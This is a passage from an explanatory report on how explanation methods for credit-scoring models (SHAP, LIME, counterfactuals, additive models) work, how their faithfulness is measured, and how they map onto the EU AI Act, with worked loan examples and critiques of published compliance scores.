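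Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives a worked example from a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, the starting value and three components add up as follows:

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.920

The sum is on a log-odds scale and corresponds to a survival chance of about 13%. Nearly all of the sum comes from the component for age and ticket class, which greatly lowers the odds for adults in third class.

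Whoever builds such a model decides how many inputs to use, whether to allow pairs of them, and how smooth the curves must be. These decisions affect both accuracy and readability. In Koike's tests on bike-hire data, adding pairs to an EBM cut its typical error from about 100 to 49. But Koike argues that the curves an EBM learns are often too jagged for anyone to check against what experts know, and proposes restricting each component to a single smooth hill or valley. A vendor therefore can't show that its model is interpretable just by naming the type, since a model of the same type with three hundred jagged curves would help a loan officer very little.

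### SHAP: dividing up the gap from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to measure how far each input moved a score away from the average. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the loan software uses only income and existing debt, and scores applicants from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.50 and this applicant gets 0.20, so SHAP divides a gap of −0.30 between the two inputs. Her expected score would be 0.40 based on her income alone and 0.45 based on her debt alone. The effect of each input depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages each input's effect over both orders.

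| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.30, and income gets the larger share. Her income alone would lower the score by 0.10 and her debt alone by 0.05, for a total of 0.15. The other 0.15 arises only when the two are combined, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An officer who sees only the final figures cannot tell that half of the drop came from having a low income and high debt at the same time.

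For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is its size, and v is the expected score when only the inputs in a given set are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the gap has all three properties they consider desirable: the shares add up to the actual score, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. The proof takes v as given, so the vendor still has to decide how to calculate it.

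The vendor must decide whom to compare the applicant with. If it uses approved applicants, whose average might be 0.65, the shares must add up to −0.45 and each of them may change. The choice of comparison also explains why SHAP and the scorecard give different figures for two missed payments. The scorecard deducts 80 points because it measures from a clean record. SHAP measures from the average applicant, so if that applicant has missed half a payment, it reports −40 × (2 − 0.5) = −60.

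The vendor must also decide what "knowing only her income" means. It can average the scores of people who actually have her income, or combine her income with debts drawn from all applicants. The first method can give a share to an input that the model never uses, such as a postcode, because postcode is correlated with income. That would be a poor answer for a court that wants to know what the software did with her data. The second method avoids this but tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the standard SHAP software uses the second method.

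The number of combinations doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs. Vendors with larger models usually need a shortcut, either a random sample of combinations or an algorithm designed for their type of model.

### LIME: imitating the model near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It looks for a simple model that behaves like the complex one for cases close to this applicant. The software works in four steps:

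1. It creates variants of the application by switching inputs off at random. For a loan, this could mean replacing the applicant's income with a typical income.
2. It runs the complex model on every variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of inputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

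The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The fitting step minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs.

Two inputs give only four variants. As in the SHAP example, suppose they score 0.20 with both of the applicant's real figures, 0.40 with only her income, 0.45 with only her debt and 0.50 with neither. The table shows the result for three neighbourhoods, from wide to narrow. The real application always has a weight of 1.

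| Weight with one input off | Weight with both off | Income | Debt | Her score in the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.175 | −0.125 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.200 | −0.150 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.236 | −0.186 | 0.20 |

The effect attributed to debt grows by half from the first row to the last, even though the complex model and the applicant stay the same. The proper width depends on how similar another applicant must be to count as "near", so no row is the right one. The linear model is also not guaranteed to reproduce her actual score of 0.20. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values under one set of weights, and criticised LIME's usual weights as heuristic.

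The person running LIME also chooses the distance measure, the number of variants and the number of inputs to report. With many inputs, LIME tests only a random sample of variants. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) notes that this sampling makes LIME's results vary a lot between runs. As a safeguard, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing users the result. A loan officer could then ignore the reasons when the fit is poor.

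### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. Ideally, such an explanation describes the smallest change that would have produced the result the person wanted.

The applicant in the example scores 0.20, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above, so she needs another 0.30. Near her, the score rises by 0.03 for every extra €1,000 of income and by 0.05 for every €1,000 of debt she repays:

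- Income alone: 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10, so she needs €10,000 more a year.
- Debt alone: 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, so she needs to owe €6,000 less.

She could also combine the two, for instance with €5,000 more income and €3,000 less debt. All these answers assume that the score keeps rising at the same rate up to the threshold. In a complex model the rate may change, so the vendor should enter the new figures and check that the software approves the loan.

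SHAP attributes the larger share of the gap to income, but the counterfactual shows that the smallest change in euros that would get her approved is to repay debt. Both are correct, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant and the counterfactual measures how far she is from approval. If she saw only the SHAP figures, she might look for a better-paid job when repaying €6,000 would have been enough. A rule that required only "an explanation" would let the vendor choose which one she sees.

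When a model has many inputs, software has to search for the answer. Wachter and colleagues look for a new set of inputs x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target score y′, and the second penalises distance from the person's real data x. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. Measured in euros, repaying €6,000 is a smaller change than earning €10,000 more. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the amount the input typically varies between people. If incomes typically lie €8,000 from the median and debts €3,000, the income change counts as 1.25 and the debt change as 2, which makes the income change the smaller one.

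Their own experiment shows that a careless choice of distance measure can produce very bad advice. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, an unadjusted measure produced the advice to raise the average to 8.4, which is impossible. The recommended measure produced the advice to raise the exam score to 34.9, with no change in grades.

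The vendor must also decide which inputs a counterfactual may change, and leaving out those an applicant cannot control can hide discrimination. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students included being white, which revealed that the network used race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

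Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignore that one change can involve others, as when a person grows older while saving. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that people also use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, in which case one figure can be wrong without affecting the others.

### Heat maps for images

These methods are harder to apply to a chest scan or a photograph of a face, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random combinations of patches and use LIME to find which patches most support the model's answer. Other methods colour each part of the image by its influence on the output, usually as a heat map laid over the picture.

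A heat map shows where the relevant information is but not how the model uses it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a dog, where the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Highlighted patches also cannot represent a property of the whole image, such as a sepia tint.

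Counterfactuals often explain nothing to people when the input is an image, because the smallest change that makes a model classify the image differently is too slight to see.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models wherever possible. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones.

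Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and accused the tool of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS might use factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, but not race itself. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produced them.

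Rudin adds that complexity makes clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does, but no company could make much money from selling them.

Her point about faithfulness is strongest against methods that approximate a model, such as LIME. A counterfactual is a claim about what the software does with particular inputs, and the bank can check it by running the software again. It can be correct even if it leaves a lot out. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that a linear model with hundreds of inputs is no easier to understand than a complex one, and that a method that works on any model lets developers compare several. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to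 the Real World* proposes attaching cards to post-hoc explanations as a compromise.

The most important disagreement is about accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data in tables with meaningful columns. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and she gained more by understanding and correcting the data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

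The best recent evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The table gives the October 2026 ratings listed in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new model. The first four methods benefited from tuning and from combining several versions, while the last two ran on default settings.

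| Method | Type | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Interpretable | 988 | 1,070 |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,254 | 1,302 |
| XGBoost | Many decision trees | 1,359 | 1,365 |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees | 1,411 | 1,416 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pre-trained neural network | 1,859 | 1,845 |
| Kumo-Tabular | Pre-trained neural network | 1,957 | 1,920 |

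Predicting who will default is a classification task, and for such tasks XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 59% of datasets, a modest advantage. Linear models do much worse, so Rudin's claim holds up better for modern additive models than for the simplest ones. The pre-trained networks, which barely existed when she wrote, are far ahead of both. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes them as opaque, although it finds some interpretable structure inside.

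Elo measures how often a method wins, and the margin can be tiny. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the pre-trained network TabICL scored 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. The loss of accuracy is larger where many inputs interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on such data but remain competitive on small tables.

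No benchmark can settle the matter for a particular lender. TabArena leaves out data that change over time, as lending data do when the economy changes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a vendor cannot pick the best interpretable method in advance.

The vendor can, however, run the comparison on its own loans. In the earlier example, its old scorecard ranked the defaulter below the good borrower 76% of the time, and its 400 trees did so 81% of the time. An additive model might reach 80% or 81%, and the vendor would then have little reason to prefer the trees, which it can explain only through estimates. If the additive model reached only 76%, switching to it from the trees would mean lending to more people who cannot repay and refusing more people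 who could.

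## Can the quality of an explanation be scored?

If the vendor keeps its 400-tree model, it has to show that the reasons displayed beside each score are right. The software may report that two missed payments cost an applicant about 70 points, but nobody can look that figure up inside the model. Researchers have developed tests of an explanation's faithfulness, stability and complexity (how much a reader has to take in).

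### How the tests work

Most faithfulness tests change the inputs that an explanation mentions and record what the model does.

| Test | What the vendor would do | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replace the highest-ranked inputs with neutral values, one after another, and see how fast the low score recovers | A neutral value exists, and the model can sensibly score the altered application |
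| Insertion | Start from a neutral application, restore the highest-ranked inputs first, and see how soon the low score returns | The same, although the application is almost entirely artificial at the start |
| Infidelity | Change inputs by random amounts and compare the actual change in score with the change the explanation predicts | The effects of different inputs add up |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of inputs and check that groups with larger attributions move the score more | Only the relative size of the attributions matters |
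| Max-sensitivity | Alter the application slightly, many times, and record the largest change in the explanation | The model treats these near-identical applications alike |
| Complexity | Count the inputs or rules listed, or measure how far a few inputs dominate | Shorter explanations are better |

The last two tests do not check whether an explanation is true. Software that gave missed payments as the reason for every refusal would produce perfectly stable and very brief explanations, even when that reason was false.

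The choice of neutral value strongly affects the scores. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier and found that the ranking depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that even with a linear model, one group of methods is optimal if the test sets pixels to zero and a different group is optimal if it adds random noise. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images unlike the classifier's usual inputs. Loan data have the same problem, because replacing inputs, which SHAP also does to calculate its shares, can create applicants who could not exist.

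The result also depends on which inputs the test changes together. In the earlier two-input example, the applicant scored 0.20. The table compares the actual rise in her score with the rise implied by SHAP and by LIME using its narrowest neighbourhood.

| Replaced with typical values | Actual rise | SHAP predicts | LIME predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.236 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.186 |
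| Both | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.422 |

LIME scores as more faithful than SHAP if the test changes one of the two inputs at a time, and SHAP scores as more faithful if the test changes both together. A vendor allowed to choose the test could therefore pick the one that favors its preferred method.

### Do rival metrics agree?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight faithfulness tests and argues that they disagree because they rely on different interpretations of what an explanation claims, not because of measurement error. A list of reasons for a refusal might mean that the refusal depended on those inputs, or that those inputs would have been enough to produce it, and the list can be right on one reading but wrong on the other.

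Their main example concerns the notices in which US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved one. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. If that figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

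Testing one change at a time would not always be better. If the lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would show no effect from either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the test must depend on the notice's purpose. For refusals, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold.

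Only some metrics agree with each other. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods in *DocXEval*, using models that read documents such as receipts and forms. Several faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation and a version of deletion, ranked the methods similarly. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the other faithfulness metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one metric often came last by another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

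Metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) therefore tested them on deliberately damaged explanations. The tests used 13 real datasets in table form, which makes the results more relevant to lending. One version added noise to the explanation, and another shuffled it, so that, for example, the effect of five missed payments might be attached to a clean record. The table shows how often each metric rated the intact explanation better than the damaged one. Guessing would give 50%.

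| Metric | Against a slightly noisy version | Against a shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's own metric | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% |

The infidelity metric usually gave the better score to the shuffled explanation. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric's focus on the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated an explanation is. Noise tends to exaggerate a few inputs, so the damaged versions looked simpler and scored better. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the form of damage may have suited some metrics, including their own. Even so, a standard that rewarded short explanations without also testing faithfulness could favour wrong ones.

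One proposed metric adds up the effects an explanation describes and checks how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new cases, with 1 being a perfect score. SHAP averaged 0.80, partial dependence plots (PDPs, curves of the average prediction as one input varies) 0.70, and LIME 0.54. But PDPs slightly beat SHAP in all five designs that used artificial data with independent inputs, so the quality of an explanation method depends partly on the data.

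### A compliance score for explanation methods

Sovrano and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to connect such properties to the AI Act. A legal expert on the team read the Act's provisions on explanation and decided which properties each one requires.

| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives (every input named had an influence) | Required | Preferable | Required |
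| No false negatives (no influential input is missing) | Required | Required | Required |
| Completeness (covers the model's full rationale) | Not required | Reasonable | Required |
| Stability | Required | Required | Required |
| Adversarial robustness (hard to manipulate) | Partial | Required | Required |
| Sparsity (few inputs or rules) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Level of detail | Not required | Not required | Required |
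| Scope | One output | Both | Whole model |
| Timing | After the output | Both | Before use |

The first three properties make up faithfulness, the next two make up robustness, and sparsity and detail make up complexity. Sovrano and colleagues then scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. Besides PDPs, LIME and SHAP, these include simple decision trees that imitate the model, RuleFit, which combines rules from many trees, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to guide RuleFit. ICE draws a PDP-style curve for each individual, and Anchors finds a short if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output. CEM looks for the smallest set of present or absent features behind an output, and DiCE generates several counterfactuals.

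The last column below applies their formula for Article 86 to all ten. They published totals for only the top three.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Completeness | Stability | Adversarial robustness | Sparsity | Detail | Article 86 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
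| CEM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| ICE | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.53 |
| Decision trees | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| PDP | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Excluded |

PDPs drop out because they describe the whole model, while Article 86 concerns a single decision. For the other methods, the formula divides each mark by 5 and takes a weighted average within each category:

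category score = Σ (λ × mark ÷ 5) ÷ Σ λ

The legal weight λ is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. The total is the plain average of the categories that the article covers. For SHAP under Article 86:

- Faithfulness: (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.00
- Robustness: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.80
- Complexity: 0.60
- Total: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.80

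Anchors scores 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness and 1.00 for complexity, an average of 0.68. SHAP also ranks first for the other two groups of provisions, scoring 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV.

### How much weight can the score bear?

The marks are expert judgements based on published studies. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one. A 5 means that a method fully exhibits a property. But they set the marks by comparing the ten methods with each other, so a 5 does not show that a method meets the law's requirements.

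To test the ranking, they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order did not change. They did not vary the marks, which matter more. SHAP has equal marks on both faithfulness properties that Article 86 requires, and equal marks on both robustness properties, so its total is 0.80 whatever the weights. If its two fives became threes, the total would fall to 0.667, just behind Anchors at 0.678.

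Those fives are open to question, partly because Sovrano and colleagues award them for exact SHAP values and accept that the approximations used in practice can be less faithful. Some theorems about feature attribution also give reason to doubt them. A single mark also hides variation between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across many models of similar accuracy. For models of Californian house prices, SHAP's faithfulness, measured as a rank correlation, averaged about 0.62. On data with 11 correlated chemical measurements, scores were only about 0.3.

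The legal mapping is also debatable, because it does not require sparsity under Articles 13 and 14 even though Article 13(2) demands "concise" information. If sparsity were a full requirement, SHAP would still rank first for these articles, but CEM would rise from fourth to second and PDPs would fall from third to sixth. Sovrano and colleagues could reply that Article 13(2) concerns the instructions for use, not each explanation on the screen.

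The scale would also be a poor basis for a pass mark. Since the lowest mark is 1 out of 5, a method that failed on every property would still get 0.20. More importantly, the score measures the method, not how a vendor uses it, so a careful vendor and a careless one would both get 0.80 for using SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues say that the totals do not prove compliance and offer them as a guide to promising methods. A vendor could reasonably use them to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to test the explanations its own software produces.

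### Other proposals for checking compliance

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* assesses individual systems. It breaks the Act's requirements into 48 parts and assigns 66 checks to them. Only two of the eight transparency checks are tests. One verifies that the system provides understandable explanations using a recognised technique, and the other checks whether visual tools highlight relevant parts of the input. Neither test has a metric or a threshold, so they check only that explanations are present, as the levels in IEEE 7001 do.

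Some of the paper's legal claims are doubtful. It places the duty to keep logs in Article 18, which covers documentation, but that duty is in Article 19. Its case study, a system that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles, treats the Act's high-risk requirements as directly applicable, although they apply to vehicles only through vehicle law.

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes continuous measurement with numerical thresholds. Each week, the provider samples 500 decisions and gives each explanation a quality score:

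quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability over time

Confidence is the share of the variation in predictions that SHAP's top eight inputs account for. Agreement compares the rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability compares explanations of similar decisions from week to week. A decision counts towards "explainability debt" if its best explanation scores below 0.75.

Explanations are worth monitoring after launch, because a model's inputs can drift while its accuracy holds steady. But none of the three components tests whether an explanation is correct. The confidence component gives higher scores to concentrated explanations, much like the complexity metrics that gave better scores to damaged ones. The agreement component lowers the score of a good SHAP explanation whenever LIME gives a bad one, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models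 on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME unreliable at the settings it tested.

The case study's figures are also inconsistent. Pathak followed a fraud detection system for a year and reports that a breach of the 0.25 limit on explainability debt was predictable six months ahead. But the debt on the day of the audit was 0.23, which is below the limit. It had risen from 0.11 over 51 weeks, or about 0.002 a week, while Pathak reports 0.008.

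TRACE also misreads several provisions of the Act:

| Provision | What TRACE takes it to cover | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Explanations on demand for regulators and individuals, since 2 August 2026 | Information for deployers, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 14(5) | Overriding anomalous outputs | Two-person checks on remote biometric identification |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Post-market monitoring | Data management; monitoring is in point (h) |
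| Article 26(5) | Logging | Monitoring by deployers; logs are in Article 26(6) |
| Recital 47 | Contesting individual decisions | The safety of products such as robots and medical devices |

The system in the case study is probably not high-risk. Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring, and a legal commentary on Mondaq applies the exclusion whenever fraud detection is the main purpose. If so, a company that used TRACE's compliance table as evidence would be citing the wrong law.

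### What a pass mark would need

A pass mark for explanations requires a right answer to compare them with. The scorecard has one, since anyone can add up the points. The 400 trees have no independent record of how much each input truly contributed. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without such a record, most metrics show only how explanation methods compare with each other. The vendor could test its method on simple models whose workings it knows, but success there would not guarantee that the method works on the trees.

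Counterfactuals are easier to check than claims about how much an input contributed, because the vendor can rerun the application with the inputs changed. For example, nobody can check the claim that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 70 points without knowing whom she is being compared with and which other inputs stay fixed.

A standard would have to settle those points in an agreed test. For refused loans, it could require the vendor to take the input behind each listed reason, replace it with the value typical of applicants just above the cut-off, rerun the model, and compare the change in output with the figure on the screen. The test would still mishandle some inputs that act together, so the standard would also need a rule for them, perhaps requiring the software to report them as a pair.

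Finally, the threshold needs a justification. Pathak's 0.75 came from four weeks of consultation with lawyers, compliance staff, engineers and managers, rather than from evidence about the effects of worse explanations. A better argument would start from the harm that poor explanations cause. If a bank refuses 20,000 people a year, a 95% pass mark allows it to give 1,000 of them the wrong main reason, and some of those people will miss an error in their records that they could have had corrected. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily they can get a human review.

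A strict threshold could also fail a vendor whose explanation method works as well as it can. Selbæk and Hammer point out that when a model relies heavily on interactions between inputs, no explanation that only adds up the inputs' separate effects can closely reproduce the model. The vendor would then have to use a different kind of explanation or a simpler model.

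## What can explanations not guarantee, and what could providers disclose instead?

A vendor whose explanations pass every faithfulness test still cannot guarantee that readers will draw the right conclusions from them. If the screen shows that two missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 70 points, the loan officer will probably assume that they would lower similar applicants' scores by about as much. The applicant will assume that a cleaner record would help her. Both conclusions are about cases the software has not explained. Several theorems show when such conclusions have no basis, even if the vendor is honest and its calculations are exact.

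### What an explanation reveals about other cases

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what people can learn from an explanation that they couldn't work out from the score alone. Suppose the loan officer knows only that the vendor's model is a decision tree. The score of 550 lets her rule out every tree that would have given this applicant a different score. The remaining trees form the set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more of them, leaving the set F_explain.

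Now take a random sample S of other applicants and list every combination of scores that the remaining trees could give them. The explanation is informative if it can shorten that list:

P(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the second list contains everything on the first and at least one more item. If the probability is zero, the officer learns nothing from the explanation about how the software treats other applicants.

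How informative an explanation is depends on what the reader already knows about the model. If the reader knows that the score rises in a straight line with income, an applicant's score and the slope at her income determine the whole line, so the slope is very informative. But if the line might have wiggles too small to change any score noticeably, the slope at her exact income could be steep, flat or negative, and it reveals nothing about someone who earns €50 more.

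The table gives the results for decision trees.

| Explanation | Tree of any depth | Tree with a known maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
| If-then rule that usually holds | Uninformative | Informative |
| If-then rule that always holds | Informative | Informative |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Uninformative | Informative |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | Informative | Informative |

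The proofs rely on trees of unlimited depth, which can give any applicant her own branch. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or invented people who share at least one exact value with her. Someone could therefore change the vendor's tree to give 1,000 other applicants any scores they liked without changing her score or SHAP values, and the officer could not tell the changed tree from the original.

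A guaranteed nearest counterfactual is different because it implies that the bank would also refuse anyone closer to the applicant than that point. But the search software that vendors use stops at a reasonably close point without proving that it is the nearest. Collecting more explanations does not help either, because the negative results hold for any finite number.

SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly in an additive model, but even there it can be uninformative if the model's curves can jump without limit. This is a reason to restrict additive models to smooth curves, as Koike proposes.

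These results use a strict standard, under which an explanation is uninformative unless it rules out some pattern of scores. A model trained on real lending data is unlikely to give 1,000 people absurd scores, so an explanation can still be a reasonable clue. The SHAP proof also assumes that no two applicants share an exact value, which is plausible for income but not for the number of missed payments. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, but they are concerned about high-risk decisions, where people expect explanations they can rely on.

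The vendor's 400 trees have a maximum depth, but knowing it would help the officer very little, because if each tree is three questions deep, their sum can behave like a single tree 1,200 questions deep. The theorems concern whether an explanation carries any information, and Günther and colleagues leave the question of how much to future work.

### Correlated inputs and retrained models

The vendor retrains its model every January. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what retraining does to a list of the most important inputs overall, such as one based on average SHAP values. They consider three properties:

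- The ranking is faithful if it matches the order of importance in each model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are so closely correlated that a model can rely on either. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it has to keep income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

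Caraker and colleagues verified this proof with the proof checker Lean. They argue that retraining must be able to reverse the ranking of two correlated inputs when the inputs have equal effects and the training process treats them alike. If the effects differ enough, the ranking can be stable. It is harder to determine how often reversals happen in practice. The table shows how often two retrained models ranked a pair of inputs in opposite orders in their simulations.

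| Correlation | Equal effects | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The exact boundary is uncertain because the same paper reports two reversal rates for a correlation of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2, 48% in one place and zero in another. Its claim that ranking correlated inputs is a coin flip fits the table when the inputs have equal effects or a correlation close to 1, but not when they are less closely correlated and their effects clearly differ. Even so, unstable rankings are common. Caraker and colleagues found some in 68% of 77 public datasets.

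The theorem concerns overall rankings, but Caraker and colleagues also looked at the reasons lenders give for individual refusals. At a correlation of 0.9, 28% of the reasons changed from one retrained model to another. None changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, but 20% did at 0.3. The researchers attribute this pattern to differences in the inputs' importance, which were large enough at moderate correlations to keep the order stable.

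Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report inputs with equal effects as tied. They say this reduces reversals to below 1%. The bank could then tell the applicant that her income and debt ratio jointly lowered her score. This is more honest than naming only one of them, but it describes 25 models when only one scored her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required an account of the procedure the company actually applied, and an average that includes models that never scored her might not provide one. The vendor could avoid this problem by also scoring applicants with the average of all 25 models.

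### Good advice sometimes has to jump

People often want explanations to show them how to get a better result, and they expect similar people to get similar advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some models no attribution method can meet both expectations.

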